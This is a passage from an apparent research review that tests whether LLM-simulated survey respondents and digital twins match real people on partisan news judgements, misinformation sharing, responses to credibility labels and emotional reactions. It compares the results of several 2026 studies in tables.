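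Bang and colleagues had more success by giving each simulated respondent randomly drawn traits that stayed fixed, such as little interest in politics or an unusual view on one issue. This brought the correlations closer to those in human data without making the answers erratic, although the errors were still larger than the differences between two human samples. They tested policy opinions, not sharing, but giving respondents a fixed taste for passing on absurd stories could work similarly.

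Richer personal data alone may not weaken the links. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), models predicted people's decisions from full interviews. Each of five pairs of questions posed a single trade-off in two forms. People took the same position on both questions in 33% of cases, compared with 48% in the models' predictions. The models were also no better than chance at predicting which people would be consistent.

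### What the simulations got right

Simulated respondents did better at matching the overall distribution of answers. Choi and colleagues measured how far answers would have to move, on average, to turn the simulated distribution into the human one. For willingness to share health claims, the distance averaged across all set-ups was 0.056 of the scale, or about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. For belief in those claims, it was 0.100, or 0.6 points. In all three surveys, the simulated distribution was closer to the human one for sharing than for belief.

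Agreement about individuals was weaker. The next table gives the rank correlations between simulated and human answers with the original prompt.

| Outcome | Lowest and highest of 13 set-ups | All set-ups averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Health: belief | 0.05 to 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Health: sharing | 0.17 to 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Climate: belief | 0.12 to 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Climate: sharing | 0.10 to 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Politics: belief | −0.02 to 0.43 | 0.32 |
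| Politics: sharing | −0.07 to 0.10 | 0.02 |

In five of the six rows, the averaged answers give some indication of who is more susceptible. The exception is sharing in the Korean survey, where the simulated answers barely distinguished keen sharers from reluctant ones, even though their overall distribution was fairly close to the real one (a distance of 0.079). The profiles may have contained too little relevant information, since they explained only 4% of the variation in what real respondents would share.

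No model was best throughout. GPT-5.1 had the highest correlation for belief in the Korean survey, but several other models did better on belief in the two American surveys. Step-by-step reasoning helped some weaker models. For example, it reduced the distance between OLMo's simulated climate beliefs and people's actual ones from 0.435 to 0.256. Moving the network information to the end of the prompt made little difference to most results, while summary scores helped some models and hurt others.

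Simulations can also score well at predicting belief when sharing is not involved. In *BeliefSim*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether a person would judge a claim true. On one dataset, in which 409 people each judged the same 100 claims, the models were right 90.9% of the time when given a person's demographics and the typical beliefs of their demographic group. But they were right 88.9% of the time when told nothing about the person, so nearly all of their accuracy came from the claims themselves. On a second dataset, of rumours about news events and disasters, the same information about people raised accuracy from 56.8% to 65.6%. Even that gain may be somewhat inflated, because Borah and colleagues tried seven kinds of belief and reported the one that worked best.

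## Do twins stand in for people when the news is partisan?

Much false news makes one party look good and the other look bad, and people are more willing to share stories that favour their own side. A digital twin's prompt states its human's party and ideology, so the twin has the information it needs to show the same preference. Twins can still get politics wrong in several ways, and evidence for one of these errors is not evidence for the others. They may misjudge people's average political leaning, exaggerate the differences between parties, or misjudge how partisans respond to an intervention such as a warning label.

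### Two errors in one set of answers

One of the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues shows how the first two errors combine. It asked 400 Americans and their twins about hidden fees, such as hotel resort charges, and whether the government should regulate pricing. Support for regulation ran from 1 to 7, and ideology from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative). The published regression implies one line for people and another for twins:

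people: support = a − 0.44 × ideology

twins: support = a + 0.44 − 0.97 × ideology

Here *a* is the support of a person with average ideology, and ideology is the number of steps from that average towards the conservative end. The extra 0.44 is the twins' error in average leaning, as they favour regulation more than people do. The twins' steeper slope exaggerates the political difference. Support falls by about 1.8 points among people from one end of the ideology scale to the other, and by 3.9 among twins.

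The size and direction of a twin's error therefore depend on whom it represents. For someone two steps more liberal than average, the twin is 1.5 points too favourable to regulation. For someone one step more conservative than average it is almost exactly right, and for someone two steps more conservative it is 0.6 points too unfavourable. A researcher who looked only at the overall average would conclude that twins are too liberal, and would miss that twins of strong conservatives are too conservative.

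### Do twins lean left?

The evidence that twins are more liberal than their humans is mixed. Toubia and colleagues' results on vaccination and immigration suggested they are, and the result on regulation does too. But another study by Peng and colleagues, on redistribution, found errors in both directions. It compared about 1,150 people with their twins on two questions, each scored from 1 to 5.

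| Question | People's average | Twins' average | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the government improve poor people's living standards? | 3.55 | 3.44 | 0.62 |
| Would you pay higher taxes for better health care for all? | 3.27 | 3.61 | 0.61 |

Twins were slightly less supportive than people of government help for the poor but more willing to pay taxes for health care. These differences don't fit a general shift to the left, which would have raised both averages.

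The correlations are about three times the average across all 164 outcomes, so twins can be fairly good at ranking people on a political question. Party and ideology are probably good predictors of someone's views on redistribution, but less useful for predicting whether they would share a story about a stolen toilet.

Pew Research Center, which surveys US public opinion, has also tested synthetic surveys. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys using digital twins estimate the public mood poorly, with especially frequent errors for Republicans and Black adults. Frequent errors for one party can distort the comparisons between parties that studies of partisan news rely on. The finding does not show whether the simulated Republicans are too liberal or too conservative.

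### Do twins exaggerate the distance between parties?

The slope for regulation is the clearest case of exaggeration in full twins. The redistribution study may show the same problem. Twins usually vary less than people do, but on these two questions they varied more and chose the ends of the scale more often. Their standard deviations were 1.65 and 1.53, against 1.28 and 1.36 for people. A chapter of the Pew report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), also finds that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups and to portray some answers as nearly universal. That finding is about demographic groups in general, not parties in particular.

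Political headlines can produce the opposite error. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared 522 Americans with three language models. The participants rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. For every human rating, each model received a short description of the participant, with political affiliation and sometimes age, gender or education, and rated the same headline.

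People rated politically neutral headlines as the most accurate. They rated headlines from their own side 0.70 points lower and headlines from the other side 1.20 points lower, a partisan gap of 0.50. No model had a larger gap than people did. The gap was 0.43 for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma 2 and about zero for Llama 3.2.

This is the best evidence that a model can imitate partisan judgement of news. GPT-5.2 ranked neutral, friendly and hostile headlines in the same order as people did and came within 14% of the human gap, although it had only a few facts about each person. The other two models are much smaller (about 9 billion and 3 billion parameters), so their failures are weak evidence about the large models that researchers use for twins.

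Models exaggerated ideology on regulation but not on headlines, possibly because "conservatives oppose regulation" is a familiar association in their training text, while judgments of a headline's accuracy also depend on how plausible the story sounds. The studies also used different models and different amounts of personal data, so the contrast may have nothing to do with the questions. In the experiment on news features, twins reacted more than people to a political label on non-political stories, which suggests that a label alone may produce more exaggeration than a real political story.

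### Donors to both parties

In Peng and colleagues' study of political donors, twins got the overall partisan gap right but misrepresented partisan feeling. The 799 participants and their twins each read ten short descriptions of people they might meet at a neighbourhood barbecue. The descriptions varied the person's party, job, donation history and current donations. Participants and twins rated their overall impression of each person on a nine-point scale.

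The table shows how each kind of donation changed the rating, compared with giving to neither party.

| The person donates to | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own party | +0.60 | −0.34 |
| The opposing party | −2.76 | −3.19 |
| Both parties, no reason given | −0.80 | −0.11 |
| Both, to work well with whoever wins | −1.52 | −0.76 |
| Both, to attract talent to their business | −1.43 | −0.98 |
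| Both, to find common ground | −0.07 | +0.66 |
| Both, to support good ideas from either party | +0.06 | +0.76 |

People clearly penalised someone who donated to both parties when they were given no reason for the donations, while twins barely did. When the donor talked about finding common ground, people were neutral and twins approved. A campaign adviser who tested bipartisan giving on twins would expect it to improve a donor's reputation, but among people it at best left that reputation unchanged.

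Twins also failed to reproduce people's favoritism toward their own party. People thought better of someone who donated to it, whereas twins thought slightly worse of that person. Peng and colleagues report no significant difference between people and twins in how they judged donors to the opposing party, but the figures they quote match the row for politically independent participants in their regression table. The row for the opposing party shows that twins were significantly harsher than people.

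The total partisan gap nevertheless comes out almost the same. The regressions also estimate the effect of the described person's own party label. Sharing the participant's party instead of belonging to the other one was worth 0.10 points among people and 0.56 among twins. Adding the label and the donation together gives the gap between a fellow partisan who funds the participant's party and an opponent who funds the other:

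people: (0.60 + 2.76) + 0.10 = 3.46

twins: (−0.34 + 3.19) + 0.56 = 3.41

People responded mainly to what the person did with their money, while the label contributed much more to the twins' total partisan effect than to people's. Checking only the total would miss this difference and suggest that twins reproduce partisanship almost perfectly.

Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for the twins' mild treatment of donors to both parties. Language models may learn in training to play down conflict between groups, or twins may lack the emotions that drive partisan hostility. Neither explanation fits easily with the twins' harsher treatment of donors to the opposing party. A simpler possibility is that twins give the answers that sound best in public, namely that cooperation across party lines is good and money in politics is a little suspect. Peng and colleagues find signs elsewhere that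 twins give more socially desirable answers than people do.

The features in the descriptions explained 55% of the variation in twins' ratings but only 18% in people's. Evidently, people with the same politics disagreed about the same donor much more than twins did.

### Political questions compared with other subjects

To find out where twins do well, Peng and colleagues gave each of the 164 outcomes overlapping labels, such as "political" or "cognitive". They then estimated how each label related to the correlation between twins and people, allowing for differences between the 19 studies.

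| Higher correlation | Lower correlation |
|---|---|
| Thinking skills and rationality | Politics |
| People's dealings with technology | Questions with a respectable answer |
| Conflict, helping others, judging others, personality | Positive or negative evaluations |
| Answers on a rating scale | Questions whose wording varied between participants |

Only 12 outcomes have the political label, and the donor study is the only one in which it applies to at least half the outcomes. That study's outcomes also commonly have the other three labels in the right-hand column: respectability, evaluation and varied wording. With so few political outcomes, the analysis can't cleanly separate the effect of politics from the effects of those three. An experiment on partisan news would probably combine all four. The result is a reason for caution about political questions, but it doesn't hold for all of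 them, since the correlations on redistribution were above 0.6.

Peng and colleagues also tested which people have the most accurate twins, by training a model made of many small decision trees to predict each twin's accuracy from its human's demographic answers. The model predicted higher accuracy for political moderates than for people with strong political views. The accuracy measure covers all topics, not just politics, so this result doesn't show that twins wrongly predict strong partisans' reactions to news.

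The regulation study suggests one possible cause, which is that twins exaggerate how much answers vary with ideology and so make large errors at the ends of the ideology scale. Another possible cause is that moderates give more middling answers, which are easy to match for a twin that avoids extremes. In either case, the twins are less accurate for the people who matter most in a study of partisan misinformation.

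### How partisans respond to credibility labels

Twins that match people's static opinions may not match how those opinions change in response to an intervention. Hoq and Weninger tested this with labels that presented an AI system's verdict on each headline, from "Inaccurate" through "Unverified" and "Somewhat Accurate" to "Accurate". Of the 522 participants, 278 saw the headlines without labels and 244 with them.

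The table gives the effects as partial eta squared, the proportion of variation in ratings that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| Measure | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of seeing labels | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.168 |
| Difference in that effect between political groups | 0.002 | Negligible | 0.008 | 0.011 |

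GPT-5.2's responses were again close to people's. Gemma underestimated the labels' average effect but overestimated how much it differed between liberals, moderates and conservatives. Llama responded to the labels far more strongly than people did, even though it had shown no partisan gap.

The labels moved people's ratings by about 0.11 standard deviations and Llama's by about 0.9, which is eight times as much. Llama's partial eta squared is 56 times the human one because that measure grows roughly with the square of an effect. Each standard deviation is based on the group's own spread, so if Llama's ratings varied less than people's, they moved less than eight times as far in rating points.

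A small average effect can also hide larger ones that cancel out, because an "Accurate" label should raise ratings and an "Inaccurate" one should lower them. Hoq and Weninger therefore calculated the change in ratings separately for 63 combinations of headline, political group and label. The models' changes correlated with people's at 0.86 for GPT-5.2, 0.85 for Gemma and 0.72 for Llama. These are good results, but part of the agreement is easy to achieve, because any respondent that shifts its ratings in the direction of the label will match people fairly well across a mixture of labels.

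The study did not compare individual people with their simulations. Hoq and Weninger also set the models to always give the same answer to the same prompt, so the simulations of two participants with the same description could not disagree when shown the same headline and label.

### How partisans respond to rewritten news

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) matched each simulated respondent to one real person and found much larger errors. They asked whether rewriting headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel, would make conservatives more receptive to them. They started with 20 opinion headlines and chose the ten that conservatives in a pretest trusted least.

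In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced only the emotional words in headlines with milder ones. For example, "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act" became "Trump's new criticism". In the second, the model could reframe the whole headline in a style closer to conservative writing. A law that permits discrimination, for instance, became one "viewed as" permitting it. Participants saw either the original or the rewritten version of each headline, chosen at random.

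The first experiment had 176 Republicans and a simulation of each. The simulations, also run on o3-mini, were given the person's age, gender, race, familiarity with each headline, and scores for media trust, mental flexibility and attachment to conservatives as a group. This is more than a demographic description but far less than a full twin's data. The second experiment's analysis included 348 people, about half of them liberals, and the 332 with complete profiles were simulated.

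The next table shows the effect of rewriting on conservatives. The first three rows use a seven-point scale, and the last uses a scale from 0 to 6.

| Outcome | Milder words: people | Milder words: simulated | Reframing: people | Reframing: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline is trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Headline tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Open to considering the view | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
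| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |

Milder words had four clear effects on simulated Republicans, but none of these effects was statistically significant in people. A newsroom that relied on the simulation would have adopted an edit that made no measurable difference to readers. Reframing did work on people. The simulations came close to its effect on trust, with overlapping confidence intervals, but overestimated the drop in perceived bias by a factor of two and a half.

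Scaling the simulated effects down by a fixed factor would not correct for this, because the right factor differed between the experiments. For trust, a researcher would have to divide by more than five in the first experiment and by about 1.2 in the second, and could not know which to use without data from people. The simulations still correctly predicted that reframing would work better than milder words, so they could have helped researchers choose which edit to test first.

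A separate group of 100 conservatives, who saw both versions of each headline side by side, rated the milder version as less biased (59.4 against 63.1 on a 100-point scale). People can notice the change when they compare the wordings, but participants in the main experiment saw only one. The model may overreact because it seems to respond to a single charged word about as a careful reader might when comparing versions.

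The simulations also gave too little weight to how familiar people were with a topic. In the first experiment, a one-standard-deviation increase in familiarity was associated with a 0.87-point rise in people's trust in the headline. Among simulated Republicans, the rise was 0.03 points, even though each prompt stated how familiar the person was with each story.

Because o3-mini both rewrote the headlines and judged them, it might have favoured its own edits. Feroz and Kunst repeated the simulations with five other OpenAI models, and all five also showed clear effects of milder wording where people showed none. That makes simple self-preference an unlikely explanation, although models from other companies might behave differently.

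### Right direction, wrong people

The reframing experiment also shows how simulations can misidentify who will respond. Rewriting helped most with people who distrusted the media. It raised trust in the headline by 0.36 points for people one standard deviation below average in media trust and by 0.17 for those one standard deviation above. Among simulated conservatives, the effect rose with media trust, from 0.39 to 0.70. An editor using the simulations to choose an audience would have picked conservatives who already trusted the media and passed over the readers whose trust would have risen most.

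All six models also predicted larger gains in trust and openness among people strongly attached to their political group, but attachment made no measurable difference among the human participants. Three of the models predicted that liberals would react badly to the reframed headlines, but the liberals in the study did not.

An invented example shows why getting the direction right is not enough. Suppose four Republicans rate how willing they are to share two false stories, one favouring Republicans and one favouring Democrats. Each number is one person's rating for the story favouring Republicans minus their rating for the other.

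| Respondents | Ann | Bob | Cal | Dee | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Twins from model A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Twins from model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twins from model C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every model correctly shows Republicans favouring the Republican story on average. Model A doubles the size of the effect. Model B gets the average right but treats everyone as a typical Republican, so it doesn't show that Dee accounts for most of the partisan sharing. Model C also gets the average right, but a researcher relying on it would try to persuade Ann, who has no partisan preference, and leave Dee alone.

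A model can predict the direction of the effect from the general knowledge that Republicans prefer stories that favour Republicans. To get the size right, it also needs an accurate estimate of how much party matters compared with everything else about the story. To identify the right people, it needs information that distinguishes Dee from Bob, which a party label they share can't provide.

### What nobody in these studies measured

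These experiments come close to the question of sharing partisan falsehoods from several sides, but none of them asks it directly.

| Study | Simulated respondents | What they rated |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, two news experiments | Full twins | Willingness to share non-political stories |
| Peng and colleagues, regulation, redistribution and donors | Full twins | Political opinions and impressions of donors |
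| Hoq and Weninger | Short descriptions | Perceived accuracy of political headlines |
| Feroz and Kunst | Short descriptions with attitude scores | Trust, completeness, openness and perceived bias |

Pew's surveys cover public opinion rather than sharing. Choi and colleagues asked simulated respondents about sharing false claims, some political, but those respondents were based on much less personal data than a full twin.

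None of these studies tested full twins on sharing false partisan headlines and compared the results by whether the headlines fit the person's politics. Perceived accuracy can't substitute for sharing either. In Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, this fit affected people's willingness to share about twice as much as it affected their accuracy judgements. A model that exactly reproduced the partisan gap in accuracy judgements, but assumed that people share what they believe, would miss about half of the gap in sharing.

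Feroz and Kunst did not select headlines by whether they were true, so their outcomes are even further from misinformation. They point out that the same rewriting could make readers more receptive to false stories. Someone who used simulations to assess that danger would probably overestimate it for milder wording, and might misjudge which readers are at risk.

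## Do twins react to emotional content and images as people do?

Partisan news often spreads by making people angry, and other stories spread because they are frightening or funny. To study such stories with twins, a researcher needs the emotional content to affect the twin's decision to share. Suppose a false story claims that a supermarket knowingly sold spoiled baby food. A language model can describe an emotion, by writing that parents will be furious, or report one when asked, by rating its persona's anger at 6 out of 7. The emotional content affects the twin's decision if the twin is more willing to share this story than a calmer version of it.

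For a digital twin to stand in for a person in a study of sharing, emotional content has to shift its decisions about as much as it would shift the person's. The twin doesn't have to feel anything, but describing or reporting emotions isn't enough, because a model can do that without its decisions changing.

The best evidence concerns amusement. When headlines were more entertaining, twins' willingness to share rose almost as much as people's. However, accuracy reminders about entertaining news improved discernment only among the twins.

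### Gratitude and loss of control

In "Affective Primes", another of their 19 studies, Peng and colleagues tested whether an emotion carries over from one task to the next. They randomly assigned 1,000 people to one of four short writing tasks and gave each person's twin the same task. One group recalled a time when they were sincerely grateful for someone's help, and a control group described their morning routine. A third group recalled an incident they had no control over, and the fourth, its comparison group, recalled one they did control.

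Everyone then answered three sets of questions on seven-point scales. The first set measured the feeling directly, the second measured something closely related to it, and the third something more distant. The table shows how much the emotional task changed each rating.

| Writing task | What participants rated | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | Feeling grateful (direct) | +0.81 | +1.33 |
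| Gratitude | Feeling uplifted, such as optimism about humanity (near) | +0.79 | +0.77 |
| Gratitude | Concern for people hurt by tariffs and rising prices (distant) | −0.01 | +0.24 |
| Loss of control | Lacking control over one's life (direct) | +0.32 | +1.00 |
| Loss of control | Mental fatigue (near) | +0.17 | +0.87 |
| Loss of control | Wanting life to be predictable (distant) | +0.26 | +0.05 |

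Peng and colleagues report some of these changes directly. The figures for feeling uplifted and for fatigue, and people's figure for predictability, were calculated from the paper's averages and regression coefficients, so they may be off by a few hundredths.

Twins reacted more strongly than people on both direct checks, gratitude and loss of control. For gratitude, part of the gap could be a ceiling effect, because people who had only described their morning routine already averaged 5.19 out of 7, while their twins averaged 4.34. A ceiling effect can't explain the result for loss of control, where both groups started at about 2.8 and the twins' ratings rose three times as much as people's.

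The feeling affected the near measures in both groups. Twins matched people closely on feeling uplifted but greatly exaggerated the effect on fatigue. On the distant measures, they didn't reproduce the human pattern at all. Loss of control made people want more predictability but left twins almost unchanged. Gratitude didn't change people's concern about tariffs, while the twins' concern rose slightly (p = 0.08).

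Peng and colleagues write that people reacted more than twins on both concern and fatigue, but twins reacted more on both. The paper's averages show this for concern, and the combined averages for the loss-of-control task add up only if fatigue rose more among twins. The paper also repeats people's coefficients from the direct checks where it should give the effects on the near and distant measures combined. The averages imply smaller effects for people, of 0.39 for gratitude and 0.22 for loss of control, compared with 0.50 and 0.46 for twins.

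The strong direct effects may have little to do with emotion. A person recalls something that happened to them, but a twin has to invent an episode. It may then report high gratitude to stay consistent with what it wrote, as may also have happened with the accuracy reminders. The twin's account also reflected little of its human's experience, since it was only slightly closer to that person's account than a randomly chosen twin's was.

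None of the six measures records a decision or involves news. In a sharing study, the emotion would usually come from the story, which might make it easier for a twin to connect the two. But a researcher who put twins in an angry mood and then tested what they share would be relying on the kind of distant carry-over that failed here.

### Does a picture make a model more willing to share?

Peng and colleagues gave their twins only the text of headlines, so their experiments can't show how a twin would react to a photograph. *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (Plebe, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested models that process both text and images. The researchers collected 500 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half true and half false, along with the picture stored with each fact-check. Four models rated how likely a social media user would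 be to repost each item, once from the text alone and once with the picture added. The researchers then converted the ratings into decisions to share or not.

The table shows how much the picture raised the sharing rate, relative to the rate for text alone.

| Model | False news | True news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 8.3% | 2.1% |
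| Qwen2-VL | 21.2% | 8.3% |
| All four | 14.5% | 5.3% |

Relative increases make the difference between false and true news look large because the models shared false news less often without pictures. Suppose they shared 36% of false items and 50% of true ones without pictures. The average increases would raise these rates to about 41% and 53%, so pictures would increase sharing of false news by 2 to 3 percentage points more than sharing of true news. Plebe and colleagues estimated this extra effect at 2.5 points in their regression. Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant extra effect.

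A blank image made no measurable difference, which suggests that the models were responding to what the pictures showed. Pictures that mainly showed people had about the same effect as other pictures. The researchers did not compare emotional pictures with neutral ones, so the experiment is about pictures in general and only indirectly about emotion.

The models were also given personas, each built around one personality trait or a few demographic facts. Psychopathic, narcissistic and extraverted personas shared more, while neurotic ones shared less, including less true news. Personas described as Democrats shared more true news than false, but those described as Republicans shared the two at similar rates. But demographics had little influence overall. Party explained 0.2% of the variation in sharing, compared with 12% for whether the news was true. These results cover general willingness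 to share, not whether a picture affects a narcissistic persona more than a neurotic one.

Plebe and colleagues describe the effect of pictures as human-like, but they collected no human data. Instead, they estimated effect sizes from two earlier studies of people. Newman and colleagues (2020) asked whether trivia claims were true, and the estimated correlation was about 0.29. Tseng and Yuan (2023) asked whether news was credible, and the estimate was about 0.25. The figure for the models was 0.20. Neither study measured sharing, and the model figure comes from a different kind of statistical test, so the comparison supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size. The personas have no human baseline either, so the flat pattern among Republican personas could be a fair imitation of some voters or a stereotype.

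All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

### Emotional ratings of true and false headlines

*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, 2026) tested which emotions four newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, reported in response to 1,000 false and 1,000 true headlines. The models had to imagine that they could feel emotions and choose a positive, neutral or negative answer on six scales. On the anger scale, for example, the options were calm, neutral and angry.

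Every model rated false headlines more negatively than true ones on every scale. The researchers did not match the two sets of headlines on content, so the false ones may just have been more alarming. The result therefore doesn't show that the models detected falsehood.

A label stating that a headline was false made the ratings much more positive. Across all models and scales, negative ratings fell from 57% to 13% and positive ones rose from 15% to 68%. Llama 4 Scout's "calm" ratings rose from 7.5% to 99%. Only Nemotron 3 Nano's ratings stayed mostly negative or neutral. Labels confirming true headlines made little difference.

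Relief is a reasonable response to learning that an alarming story is false, but AlDahoul and colleagues cite research finding that misinformation can keep influencing people after a correction. If simulated anger disappears as soon as a label appears, a researcher could easily overestimate how much labels help real readers. The experiment has no human ratings, so it can't show how large that error would be. It also can't show what the models would have shared, since people who are equally angry about a story may differ in whether they post it.

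A second experiment, with 300 headlines of each kind, gave the models personas that differed in race, gender and age. Of 84 statistically significant comparisons between Black and White personas, 82 gave the Black persona the more negative emotions. The pattern was just as strong for headlines unrelated to race. AlDahoul and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of how real groups react. A twin's prompt also states the race of the person it represents, and nobody has tested whether the hundreds of other answers in the prompt weaken the effect. Researchers who compare emotional reactions across groups of twins could therefore be measuring the model's own associations.

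### Predicting which headlines attract readers

Researchers can also test how well a model judges emotional appeal by checking whether it predicts what a real audience responds to. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, used an archive of experiments from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for the same story and recorded which one visitors clicked most. Robertson and colleagues (2023) had used the same archive to show that negative wording attracts clicks.

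Maiorano selected 190 experiments with a clear winner and had two models rate every headline. Each model rated each headline three times as each of ten demographic personas, and 30 times as a generic reader with no persona. The table shows how often the highest-rated headline was the real winner, in the 188 experiments with complete data for each model.

| Model | Ten personas | Generic reader |
|---|---|---|
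| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | 61.7% |

Choosing at random would succeed about 30% of the time in a larger set of experiments that includes these. So the models were moderately good at predicting what attracts readers, but adding personas obscured much of that ability. Peng and colleagues' far more detailed twins also use GPT-4.1 as their base model.

Upworthy may have assigned visitors to headlines incorrectly for part of 2013 and early 2014. Without the experiments from that period, the generic reader still led the personas by 11 percentage points with Gemini and 22 with GPT-4.1, though its advantage in ranking all the headlines was no longer clear with Gemini. Personas did better than the generic reader on a set of Reddit titles (40.3% against 30.2%), but Maiorano could not confirm that the two sets of data were collected in the same way. Maiorano has a commercial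 interest in tools that simulate audiences, which makes a result unfavourable to personas somewhat more credible.

Clicks are weak evidence about sharing, because a click is private and may need only curiosity, while a share tells others something about the person who posts it. The headlines are also more than ten years old, and the models didn't see the pictures that originally went with them. The experiment does show that adding a persona can make a model's predictions about an audience worse, and that a researcher would notice this only by also running the model without one.

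### Retelling negative and threatening stories

The earliest evidence on this question was more favourable to the models. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had ChatGPT play a version of the telephone game. It summarised a story, then summarised that summary, then summarised the result again. The stories came from earlier experiments in which people had retold them to one another.

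In its retellings, ChatGPT kept the same kinds of content that people had kept. In a story about a flight to Australia, it kept negative events, such as sitting beside a man with a nasty cold, more often than positive ones, such as an upgrade to business class. The difference was about 12 percentage points. When the story mentioned a man taking an old woman's bag, ChatGPT tended to make him a thief rather than a helper. The preference for threats was much stronger. In a report on running shoes, ChatGPT was far more likely to keep a warning about sprained ankles than a remark about smelly fabric.

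The model really did resemble people here, but it was the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and its task was to shorten a text. Deciding which details to keep in a summary is different from deciding whether to share a story. A model may keep the ankle warning because it is useful to a buyer, without being any more likely to share alarming news.

However, a later paper, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), cites research in which models, unlike people, strongly preferred factual information. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found that a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, weakens strong emotion. They passed social media posts about a career change through chains of 100 retellings, and another language model rated the results. The most intense post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale of emotional intensity, while a moderately emotional one fell only from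 4.02 to 3.17.

Some emotions lasted much longer than others. The next table shows how often a post still expressed mainly its original emotion after 100 retellings, and then after one more instruction to rewrite the message for a human reader.

| Original emotion | After 100 retellings | Rewritten for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
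| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anger and anxiety largely persisted as text passed between models, but the final rewrite often turned them into hope. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that mentioning a human reader triggers the model's training to be helpful, which makes its writing more positive.

The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events survived, while Ghafouri and Ferrara measured tone. A summary can mention the sprained ankle without any of the alarm about it. Still, the later findings make it unsafe to assume that current models favor negative content as people do just because ChatGPT seemed to in 2023.

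### Anger, fear and moral outrage

Marigliano, Carragher and Carley (2026) made the closest comparison of simulated anger with human data in *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents*. They created 537 personas from the United States and Canada and simulated their emotional responses to news events, including the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the US. They compared these responses with the reactions of Facebook users. The simulated responses reproduced several patterns, such as differences between age groups, but showed less anger than people's reactions did.

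These personas were invented, so none had a human counterpart, and a Facebook reaction is not a decision to share. Marigliano and colleagues also set each persona's starting emotions with a formula that links personality traits to feelings, so some of the agreement with people may come from the formula rather than the language model.

Even when models aren't imitating anyone in particular, they express less anger than people do. *MoltNet* (2026) compared posts by AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, with posts by people on Reddit. The agents expressed more joy and trust, while people expressed anger much more often, particularly in comments.

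*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) simulated a crowd in which fear spread from agent to agent. Whether it kept spreading depended on which language model ran the agents. The paper warns against treating the result as a validated model of human crowds.

These studies offer the least evidence on moral outrage. The closest example is Ghafouri and Ferrara's disgust post, which combined moral condemnation with strong anger. After 100 retellings, 61% of its versions expressed mainly hope and only 1% mainly anger. If a twin similarly softened an outrageous story before deciding whether to share it, it would miss the reason many people post such stories. But the retellings involved no personas or sharing decisions, so this is a guess.

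No published experiment appears to have compared full twins with the people they model on sharing news that provokes anger, fear or moral outrage. Other studies can't fill the gap, because they found that models sometimes underreact to emotion and sometimes overreact. Simulated personas expressed too little anger at Facebook news, but Feroz and Kunst's simulated Republicans reacted too strongly when milder words replaced emotional ones in a headline, and Peng and colleagues' twins exaggerated both feelings they had just written about. For a false story designed to enrage people, a researcher would not know whether to adjust the twins' willingness to share it up or down.

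## Why do twins diverge from people, and do newer models or richer data fix it?

Peng and colleagues group the twins' errors into five distortions: too little individuality, stereotyping, uneven accuracy across groups, ideological bias and excessive rationality. These labels describe the errors but don't explain them, and the remedy depends on the cause. Researchers need a better base model if the current one is too weak, or need to ask people different questions if the twins are missing information. Neither change will help much if the errors mostly reflect random variation in people's own answers.

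### The pull of the base model

Peng and colleagues explain the lack of individuality by treating the base model as a prior, a starting guess about how anyone would answer. Personal data should move this guess towards the individual, but they argue that the data doesn't move it far enough. The table shows the average distance between answers, as a proportion of the scale.

| Full twins compared with | Average distance |
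|---|---|
| Demographics-only personas | 0.132 |
| Empty personas | 0.175 |
| The people they represent | 0.252 |

Twins' answers are closer to those of an empty persona than to those of their own humans. A strong prior would explain this, and also why twins' answers varied significantly less than people's on 140 of the 164 outcomes. If all twins start from the same guess and adjust it too little, their answers end up close together.

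However, the personal data shifts the answers by a distance of 0.175, or about one point on a seven-point scale, but brings twins less than a tenth of a point closer to people. Part of the shift is random, because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Much of the rest must be unhelpful, moving some twins towards their humans and others away from or past them. Giving the personal data more influence would not be enough unless the model also drew better conclusions from it.

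Even a perfect twin would not reach a distance of zero. When people answered the Twin-2K-500 questions again, their answers differed from their earlier ones by roughly 0.18 of the scale.

### Noise or missing information?

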